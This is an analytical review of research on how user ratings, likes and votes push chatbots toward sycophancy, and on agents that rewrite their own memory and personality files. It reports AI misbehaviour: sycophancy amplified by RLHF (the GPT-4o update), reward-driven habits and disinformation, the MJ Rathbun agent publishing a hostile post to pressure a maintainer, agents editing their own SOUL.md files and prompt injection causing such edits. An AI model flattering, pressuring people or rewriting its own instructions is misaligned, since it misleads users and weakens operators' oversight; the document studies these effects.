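| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 10.92 | 93% |

The audience's preference is the same in every row. An operator who lowers β from 2 to 0.25 turns an occasional flatterer into a constant one without collecting a single new rating. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, as it does in best-of-n selection, and a rare one needs a lot of help. If the flattering answer had started at 0.1%, β = 0.25 would raise it only to about 5%. (Real training only approximates the formula.)

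*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that weak training increases flattery only if flattering answers score better on average, but that this rule can fail when training is strong. Training weights answers exponentially by score, so when it is strong, a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh a poor average.

Suppose a bot flatters half the time. Its honest answers all score 1. Nine in ten of its flattering answers score 0 and the rest score 5, for an average of 0.5. Gentle training, with β = 5, lowers the share of flattery from 50% to 49%. Stronger training, with β = 1, raises it to 85%. An operator who tried gentle training first and saw flattery fall could easily conclude that stronger training would be safe.

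Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n selection, which increases a trait if the trait is common enough among the top-scoring drafts. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. (In their formula, β multiplies the reward, so a large β means weak restraint.) They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs a way to recognise false beliefs.

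### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

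OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies.

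OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product, since the company was well placed to know and had little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the company called its view an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without them.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. Asking whether people like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

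### Meta trains a model on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Meta varied only the weight it gave to users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these reactions. Before using it for training, they tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its scores closely matched the change in the rate of hearts for each version (a correlation of 0.95).

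Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
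| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so even the larger gain is an increase from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain could plausibly be anything from 1% to 19%. But because the versions were otherwise identical, this is the clearest evidence here that real users' approval can change how a chatbot writes.

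The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. They also said goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes did so repeatedly while the person was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

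Nie and colleagues saw the same danger in thumbs-ups. A reward model trained on Chai's signal, whether the user sent another message, would instead have penalized every goodbye. Two operators trying to please their users could therefore produce bots with opposite faults, one that keeps ending conversations and one that resists ending them.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are the main uses of many hobbyist bots. The reward model tended to give proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Both trained versions became somewhat less safe.

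The faults are milder than those Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users, presumably in part because Meta kept its other rewards in place. But Han and colleagues mostly report averages, and an average over a million prompts could easily hide bad treatment of one user in fifty.

### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes the most quoted experiment on public posts. Its abstract reports that training a model for social media brought "a 7.5% engagement boost" along with 188.6% more disinformation. The "boost" means the trained model beat the original in 57.5% of head-to-head contests, where 50% would be a tie. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts tested.

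El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote posts about news articles, sales pitches for products and campaign messages for politicians. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, which produced the 188.6% figure, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the new messages for problems.

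| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Misrepresenting products | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |

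Nearly every measure got worse, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But the headline figure's counterpart for Llama, disinformation on social media, fell by 29%. Some of the errors were small. In one example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article reported at least 78. The original model had given no number.

Qwen's populism share rose from 27% to only about 30% after one round of training, which suggests that the audience's preference for populism was fairly weak or that the paired drafts were much alike. If the audience had always preferred the more populist of two independent drafts, and the model had then matched the winners exactly, the share would have risen to about 46%.

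El and Zou repeated their experiments with a different simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and other traits instead of a biography. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%, and disinformation in campaigns did not change on average. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with the simpler training. The finding that training for an audience makes a model worse in some way is therefore better supported than any single percentage.

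Real people took part in only one test. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred those from the trained Llama in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to what the simulation had predicted. This is some evidence that simulated shoppers choose as real ones do. It is weaker evidence about social media, where El and Zou did not test real readers. They suggest that real people might punish made-up claims, since people can draw on outside knowledge.

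### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

Two papers from autumn 2026 cast doubt on how much of chatbots' flattery is explained by people rewarding it. Many researchers had by then taken this explanation for granted.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 saved at different stages of training. These open models have 3 to 8 billion weights each. After base training, models like these learn from example conversations, and then from people's or other models' preferences between replies. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after the example conversations as they were at the end.

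The results were mixed. Preference training made Tülu 3 agree with the user's opinions more often (92.0% of the time, up from 84.8%), but it also made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected (45.1%, down from 50.9%). Some scores also had little room to rise. SmolLM3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before any preference training.

Even the base models agreed with users' opinions 71% to 72% of the time. Nostalgebraist had found that OpenAI's base models were much closer to 50%, so the starting point apparently varies with the model or the wording of the test. A hobbyist who starts with a finished chat model can expect it to be somewhat sycophantic before it gets any audience feedback.

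Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two replies. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, voters preferred the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. Among raters from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Some of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right.

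The two groups differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Chatbot Arena result is less reassuring than the averages, because public votes more closely resemble the likes a hobbyist's chatbot receives.

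Under the formula, even a weak preference can have a large effect. When the two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Reward models commonly turn such a preference into a reward difference equal to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(28.4/19.8) = 0.36. Suppose the bot with two answers again starts at 20% flattery, but with this smaller reward for it. Training raises the share to 26% with β = 1 and to 90% with β = 0.1, assuming the two answers differ in nothing else people care about. Weak preferences in the data are therefore compatible with both the small changes that Yang and colleagues measured and what happened to GPT-4o.

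Developers can also train in this preference without user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade a small Llama model's replies for values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible cause rather than a typical one.

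Some of what these studies count as flattery may be good manners. For example, one of the three tests that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so a bot that answers "I can see why that hurt, but you should apologise" could lose marks for the first half of the sentence. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that among replies to people seeking moral advice, those classed as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning they showed the kind of openness that helps people discuss a disagreement. This criticism is much weaker when a model abandons a correct answer or endorses a false claim.

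User ratings are best seen as one of several causes of sycophancy. Training on them can make a model more sycophantic, particularly if the developer trains heavily on them and lets other rewards weaken, but most models are already sycophantic before this training begins.

### Romance and long conversations

Expressions of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient appear to lengthen conversations, which many operators would like. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, including these two. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other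 messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

Romance and long conversations could go together because someone already attached to a chatbot will both say romantic things and stay for hours. Suppose one user has 1,000-message conversations full of endearments and another asks for recipes in ten messages. Their combined logs would show a strong link between romance and length even if endearments never kept anyone talking. Moore and colleagues adjusted their margins of error because each person contributed many messages, but this does not remove differences between people.

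The influence could also run the other way, with long conversations giving romance time to develop. Measuring only the messages still to come doesn't rule this out, because the study's only control was how far through the conversation a message appeared. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 to follow, while one halfway through a 14-message conversation has seven. Anything that tends to appear in long conversations will therefore predict more remaining messages, even if the conversation's length caused it.

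Moore and colleagues say that their work shows correlations, and that the romantic messages could promote heavy use or result from it, though their conclusion says less carefully that such themes "promoted" very long conversations. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so romance might have a different relationship to length among the many people who use chatbots without trouble. Testing the cause would require randomly assigning users to a chatbot that returns their affection or one that gently declines, then comparing how long they stay. Given what happened to some of these 19 people, one of whom died by suicide, that experiment would be hard to justify without strong safeguards.

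If an operator uses conversation length as a reward, the correlation between romance and length could do damage even if romance has no effect on length. A reward model learns whatever predicts the score. If affectionate replies tend to appear in long conversations, the model may rate affection highly, and the software will then choose affectionate drafts for everybody. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" in much the same way, although saying goodbye presumably had not made people like the conversations they were ending.

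### Applying the results to a hobbyist's bot

The results about context apply most directly because they involve no training. Many companion bots put notes about the user before every message, a setup close to the one that increased inappropriate agreement in the test of 14 models. An operator can test for this in an afternoon by asking the bot the same doubtful questions with and without the notes.

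Training is within a hobbyist's reach too. El and Zou's models had about 8 billion weights, and they trained only a small add-on to each, whereas one iteration of Meta's heart-trained model kept 256 high-end processors busy for a day or two. But a hobbyist who copied El and Zou would be training the bot for GPT-4o-mini's idea of an audience. It seems to predict shoppers fairly well. It is less likely to know why a bot's regulars love a running joke from last March. (Simulated readers may be a better guide on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents.)

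Feedback from a bot's real audience reflects the right people's tastes, but there is often too little of it. If a bot earned hearts as rarely as Meta's, its operator would need around 230,000 replies from each of two versions to have a good chance of detecting even the 28% improvement. At 200 replies a day in total, that would take more than six years. Public bots can collect more feedback per post because dozens of people can like the same one. With little data, the reward model may learn from chance differences in likes rather than the audience's tastes, and the bot may then spend months imitating a few posts that happened to do well. This is a bigger risk than the bot discovering its audience's weaknesses.

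The targeting that Williams and colleagues found requires a bot that can tell its users apart. A bot that remembers people and replies to them can flatter one follower while treating the rest properly, which isn't possible when it publishes one post for everyone. In a community of 500, 2% is ten people. The operator may know them by name, which no large company can do, but this helps only if the operator reads the conversations.

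Nearly all the experiments measured approval. Simulated users gave thumbs ratings, Meta's users gave hearts, and El and Zou measured "engagement" by which of two posts people preferred. Frank's predictor, by contrast, counted hostile attention as well, and its maker thought selection made the bot less of a flatterer, if anything. A bot trained that way might become provocative rather than flattering. None of these experiments trained two copies of the same bot, one on approval and one on attention, and compared what they wrote.

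## Agents that edit their own memory and personality files, 2025 to 2026

If a bot can write to its own memory, its audience may be able to change it with one person's reply rather than thousands of likes.

Void, Cameron Pfiffer's bot on the social network Bluesky, combines a language model, which in June 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Letta, software that lets a model store text and rewrite it later. The bot wrote much of its own public documentation, including a description of itself, *Void* (2025), and the introductory file for its code, *void*. A chatbot's account of itself can easily be wrong. Void's statements about its software deserve more trust than those about its character, because anyone can check them against the code.

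### Void's memory blocks

Void keeps its notes in memory blocks, which the software places in the model's context window. *Void's Memory System Analysis*, from the project behind another Bluesky bot, phi, describes four kinds.

| Block | Contents | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| zeitgeist | What is happening on the network | Every reply |
| void-persona | The bot's character | Every reply |
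| void-humans | General notes about the people it meets | Every reply |
| One block per user | Notes about that user | When the user is in the thread |

When somebody mentions Void, the software lists everyone in the thread and adds the block of notes on each person to the context. A newcomer's block starts with a note that the bot has no information about them yet. The model then writes its reply, and can also add to a user's block, replace part of it or overwrite all of it. Afterwards the software removes the blocks from the context and stores them for the next conversation. A block holds up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, so the model eventually has to cut old notes to make room for new ones.

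How far one person's feedback spreads depends on where the model records it. Suppose a user complains that Void's replies are too long. If the model records this in her block, it can affect only threads she takes part in, including replies to other people there. If the model adds "keep replies short" to void-persona, everyone may get shorter replies from then on.

Likes don't have this kind of influence because the software passes replies, mentions and quotes to the model but discards notifications of likes and reposts. Someone who answers every post therefore reaches the model every time, even though it receives no sign of the 500 people who liked a joke without replying. Frank's predictor, by contrast, could learn from people who never wrote to the bot.

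Void also has scheduled sessions in which the model reviews recent events and writes daily, monthly and yearly journals. A remark that had no effect on the first reply could still enter the bot's memory this way. Pfiffer can limit some people's influence by listing accounts that the bot should answer only 10% of the time. He can also have the software clear the conversation history after every notification. According to the introductory file, he needed to fix a problem with how the software condensed long conversations. It could treat old memories as current instructions, which then affected unrelated replies.

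### How "voidsplaining" reached the bot's self-description

The description that Void wrote on 26 June 2025 has a section on "voidsplaining". It credits the word to a Bluesky user, @words.bsky.social, and uses it for the bot's direct, analytical and information-dense explanations.

Void had presumably been explaining things this way for a while when the user thought of a name for the habit. The user's post then reached the model, probably as a reply or a mention, and the model later used the word when describing itself. Gemini could hardly have learned such a new and obscure word in training, so the word must have been in the context. It may have come from a memory block, an old conversation that the software had retrieved, or Pfiffer's request for the description.

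The user named a style that already existed, and it is unclear whether the name then strengthened it. If the model copied the word into void-persona, it would have read the word before every later reply and might have explained things even more densely. The software backs up the agent by default, so Pfiffer may have dated copies of void-persona. Comparing replies from before and after the word appeared there would be a reasonable test, if nothing else changed around then.

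Pfiffer, the operator, also influenced the self-description by calling the bot a social scientist. The bot accordingly gives its function as analysing conversations on Bluesky, while the follower's word describes how the bot talks.

Pfiffer also runs a smaller bot, @void-2.comind.network, which makes a stronger claim in *Social Cognition in Silicon*: "I edit my own instructions. I evolve." But the same post compares the bot's persona and operating rules to ROM, computer memory that programs ordinarily cannot change. Pfiffer's logs would show more reliably than the bot's posts whether it edits its instructions.

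### OpenClaw's SOUL.md

OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, made self-editing agents available to many more hobbyists. *Autoreflection* (2026) explains how OpenClaw splits an agent across plain text files on the operator's computer. HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule, MEMORY.md holds a condensed record of the past, and SOUL.md is the personality file.

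The standard SOUL.md includes instructions for the agent to update the files that serve as its memory, and to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md itself. An agent with permission to write to the file can therefore change its character without doing anything its operator has forbidden. A stranger can also cause an edit through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a post or web page that the agent reads.

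Small edits may go unnoticed. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a program assigns work to agents based on their names and SOUL.md summaries. If the personality file of an agent called "code-reviewer" gradually changed to describe a general assistant, the program might still send that agent code to review. The system's developers had no way to detect this.

### The MJ Rathbun case

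In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun used GitHub to submit a code change to Matplotlib, a Python graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a hostile post of about 1,100 words, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh describes the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). GitHub activity records show the agent working day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period and an apology later in the same period.

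The operator came forward anonymously that month. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between several companies' models so that no company saw everything it did, and had told it to blog about its work, which saved them from reading its messages. By their account, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it to "act more professional".

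The operator left the agent running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh. GitHub or the companies supplying the models could also have cut it off. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh in case the experiment had harmed him, and that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side.

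The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes the default version. That copy comes from an April release of OpenClaw, so the February default may have differed slightly.

| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
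| Disagreement | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down" |
| Acting in public | Be careful, and ask first if in doubt | No such advice |
| Limits | Respect privacy and don't speak for the user | Don't be an asshole or leak private information; "Everything else is fair game" |
| Editing the file | Update it and tell the user | The same |

MJ Rathbun's file lacked advice from the default file that would have given the agent a reason to ask before publishing an attack on a named person. That omission may matter as much as the boasting. The agent's operator had also told it to stop asking how to respond.

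### Who wrote the file?

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These figures are his well-informed judgement, not a calculation. He favours the first explanation mainly because the agent did its research and wrote several long posts faster than a person could, and because the text had the habits and factual errors of a language model. The operator could still have been directing it, since they could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and nobody can verify an anonymous account.

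If the agent did act alone, its file could have become so combative in two ways. The operator may have written it more or less as published, in which case the attack was a foreseeable result of careless instructions. Or the agent may have gradually rewritten it in response to what it read and did. Shambaugh does not divide the 75% between these explanations, but he thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent added or changed others.

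The evidence does not settle whether the agent added lines to the file or the operator added them all. A person probably wrote "Your a scientific programming God!", since language models rarely confuse "your" with "you're", but this does not show who wrote the lines around it. Other lines read like a model's work. The agent could have added them, or the operator could have used a chatbot to help write them. The operator says they do not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. This fits the agent having added them, but an operator who wrote them might say the same to avoid blame.

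The rule about telling the user when the file changes does not help much either. The operator does not mention being told, but they paid little attention to the agent's messages, and models do not always follow such rules.

Settling the matter would require the file's history, which Shambaugh had asked for before the operator came forward. Dated copies would show when each line appeared, and a log of the agent's commands would show which edits it had made. The operator supplied only the final version. The agent also published a copy, but it matches the operator's except for the last few lines, which are missing, so it does not help date any of the lines.

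An audience may have played a part. The operator said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that had opened on 28 January. If it copied a combative attitude from posts there, other agents helped shape its file. The missing history could also show whether that happened.

### How much an edit can change

Agents sometimes revise their own descriptions when allowed to. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 simulated agents in a world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed description of itself and a copy that it could edit after collecting enough important memories. In runs of 40 steps, five agents edited their copies when the requirement was low, and one did when it was high.

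In longer runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their descriptions. The largest group, 27 rules, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the three runs for which the paper breaks down the changes, no type of agent, from the most helpful to the most ruthless, ended with fewer rules overall. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's file lacked cautions that were in the default. This is only a slight reason to suspect the operator, because all 25 agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had a prompt that invited them to compare their old and new selves, whereas MJ Rathbun ran on several models and worked on real software.

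Changing an agent's personality file, SOUL.md, can greatly affect how much it writes. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. An agent with the default SOUL.md averaged 92 words per post or comment. One with instructions in that file to speak rarely averaged 9 words, and one with instructions to explain things averaged 261. When the researchers kept the default file and changed the model, the averages ranged from 92 to 216 words. Changing the separate file of working rules had less effect, with averages from 66 to 93 words.

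The researchers chose extreme personalities, tried each on only one agent and reminded these agents of their SOUL.md at every session, so ordinary edits would probably have less effect. They also stopped the agents from editing the file, so the study measures how much an operator can change an agent by rewriting SOUL.md, not how much an agent would change itself.

Removing an agent's personality file may matter less than replacing it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five agents without SOUL.md and with a simpler system prompt, and found no clear difference over 30 hours in the range of activities they took up. This is consistent with the Moltbook results, because a personality file could change how much an agent writes without changing which activities it takes up.

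An agent's memories can affect its behaviour as much as its persona does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports transplanting personas and memories within 20 pairs of simulated agents. Either transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memories having a slightly larger effect. The two figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because an agent's memories already reflect the persona it had when it formed them.

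An edit to an agent's personality file could be hard to undo. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), experimenters replaced an agent's cautious self-description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, then let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. When they restored the cautious description but left the memories in place, the agent's behaviour did not return to where it had started. An operator who restores the default SOUL.md after an incident may therefore need to go through the memory files as well.

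### Testing whether agents follow votes

Moltbook let researchers look for audience effects in thousands of agents at once. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2.8 million agents had registered within three weeks. If votes change agents as likes changed the Laser Syriacum, an agent's posts should come to resemble those that did well.

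Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents adapt their posts to the votes they receive. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and picked out the three posts with the best scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the worst from each group. They then checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the best and away from the worst. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists within each group and calculated the distance between the averages.

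For a simple example, take an agent that writes five poems and five coding tips. The three best-scoring posts are poems and the three worst are tips. Its next ten posts are all poems. If all poems were identical and had nothing in common with the tips, the distances would be:

| | Distance to the best posts | Distance to the worst posts |
|---|---|---|
| First ten posts | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Next ten posts | 0.00 | 1.00 |
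| Change | −0.29 | +0.71 |

The researchers define net progress as the second change minus the first. Here it is 0.71 − (−0.29) = 1.00, a large move in the direction of the votes.

But the agent might have been turning to poetry anyway. To allow for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the ten scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. Some shuffles put poems at the top and others put tips there, so the average over many shuffles is zero. If agents follow votes, the real scores should produce higher values than the shuffled ones.

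They did not. Both sets of results centred on zero and almost completely overlapped. Comparing the posts' wording instead of their meaning gave the same result. Commenting on another agent's post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

### Testing whether popular agents drift

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that social rewards had drawn agents away from their stated personas. For each agent with a profile description of at least 50 characters, they found the post with the most upvotes and compared how closely the agent's posts matched the description before and after it. Of 9,214 agents, 71.0% matched less closely afterwards. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and agents with higher-scoring posts were more likely to drift.

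Their method would find such a fall even if votes had no effect, so long as agents were drifting for some other reason. Suppose an agent writes seven posts whose similarity to its profile falls steadily:

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the fourth post gets the most votes, the average is 0.55 before it and 0.35 after it. If the second post does, the averages are 0.60 and 0.40. The fall is 0.20 whichever post wins, except for the first and last, which have no posts on one side to compare. Drift would therefore still appear to follow the reward if the winner were chosen at random.

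Agents on Moltbook did drift in this way. The same study followed those that were active for at least a week and found that the running average of their similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This fall can't be compared with the larger one after a popular post, because the weekly figure includes comments and gives early activity a lasting weight. The researchers could have tested whether votes mattered by also measuring the fall after a random post from each agent. A larger fall after the most popular posts would have been better evidence that they did.

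| | Following votes | Drifting after a popular post |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Movement towards high-scoring posts | Movement away from the profile |
| Posts needed per agent | 20 | 3 |
| Comparison | The same posts with shuffled scores | The agent's own earlier posts |
| Result | No difference from shuffled scores | 71.0% of 9,214 agents matched less closely |

The first study gives stronger evidence about the effect of votes because its comparison accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. *MoltNet* provides good evidence that many agents moved away from their profiles, but little that votes caused this.

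The first study has a narrower sample, however. Agents in the *MoltNet* data averaged only seven posts, so the typical agent wrote too little to be included. Li and colleagues also found that the most active agents changed least between the first and second halves of their posts. This is partly because averages over more posts are steadier, but the test may still have mostly covered agents that were unusually hard to influence. It could also have missed a small number that did change their posts to win votes.

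### Why the results differ

Both findings can be true, because an agent that abandons its profile to post about cryptocurrency has drifted even if its poems used to get more votes. If votes did not cause the drift, the records of how Moltbook worked suggest several things that could have.

Votes were scarce. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 53.9% of 1.3 million posts and 97.3% of 6.7 million comments had no upvotes. Overall, only about one item in ten had received any. If all ten posts in a group scored zero, the software had to choose the "best" and "worst" arbitrarily. Such groups would pull the average result towards zero even if agents were following the votes they did get.

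Many agents probably never saw their votes either. They followed a checklist downloaded from Moltbook, and until about 1 March it had no step for checking replies to their own posts. Both studies used data from before that change. About 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The result for votes is therefore expected, since a score that an agent doesn't fetch cannot affect its next post, and it is weak evidence about agents whose software shows them their scores.

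Timing could also explain the drift. Chen and colleagues found that the average post received 31.7 comments in Moltbook's first eleven days but only 1.7 by mid-February, so many agents probably had their most popular post in the early rush. Many agents then began minting tokens, which they did by posting short blocks of code instead of ordinary sentences. These posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the *MoltNet* data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone, and the drift test's inclusion criteria did not exclude them. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and minted tokens in the second would have drifted regardless of how many votes it had received.

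Many agents may not have been following their profiles in the first place. *MoltNet* compared profiles with posts and comments by random other agents and found a median similarity of 0.491. The agents in the drift test averaged only 0.345 similarity to their own profiles before their most popular post. The two comparisons used different sets of text, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly, but it gives little reason to think that the agents had a strong character which votes then weakened.

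Finally, people may have made some of the changes. An operator who sees a post do well can tell the agent to write more like it, or rewrite its SOUL.md, and Wilson and colleagues showed how much effect a new file can have. The posts would then change after a success, as they did in *MoltNet*, but because the operator had responded to it rather than the agent.

### How many agents had people behind them?

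In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate from the timing of posts how many accounts were autonomous and how many were human-influenced. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it would interrupt the pattern. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting gives 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

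When Moltbook came back after 44 hours offline, agents could not post until their owners had logged them in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This provides some support for the idea that attentive owners tended to have agents that posted at irregular times. But an owner who quickly notices an outage may still leave the agent to write by itself.

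Irregular timing can also be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their study. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person. Moltbook's own changes would have produced irregular timing too. On 5 February, during the two weeks that Li studied, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits in its checklist from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and every half-hour for the next five would score 1.24, which Li's method would classify as human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

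The true share is therefore unknown. (Shambaugh says the study estimated that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots, but that figure is a share of accounts and includes real agents whose owners sometimes prompted them.) Moltbook's most famous posts appeared to show agents founding a religion, claiming consciousness and declaring war on humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. Li traced six such phenomena to their first posts and found none that had clearly started with an autonomous agent, so people may have helped create many of the posts that attracted a human audience.

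### An audience made of agents

Even a perfect test of votes on Moltbook would show only how agents respond to other agents. A person who upvotes a joke has usually found it funny, but Moltbook's agents voted partly according to their instructions. Their checklist did not include upvoting until the redesign around 1 March told them to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

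The votes also carried little information about the posts, so an agent that tried to learn from them would have learned little. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a post's length and its upvotes (a correlation of 0.063), although longer posts were much more likely to get a response. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that upvotes on Moltbook rose less than proportionally with comments, whereas on Reddit the two rise roughly in proportion.

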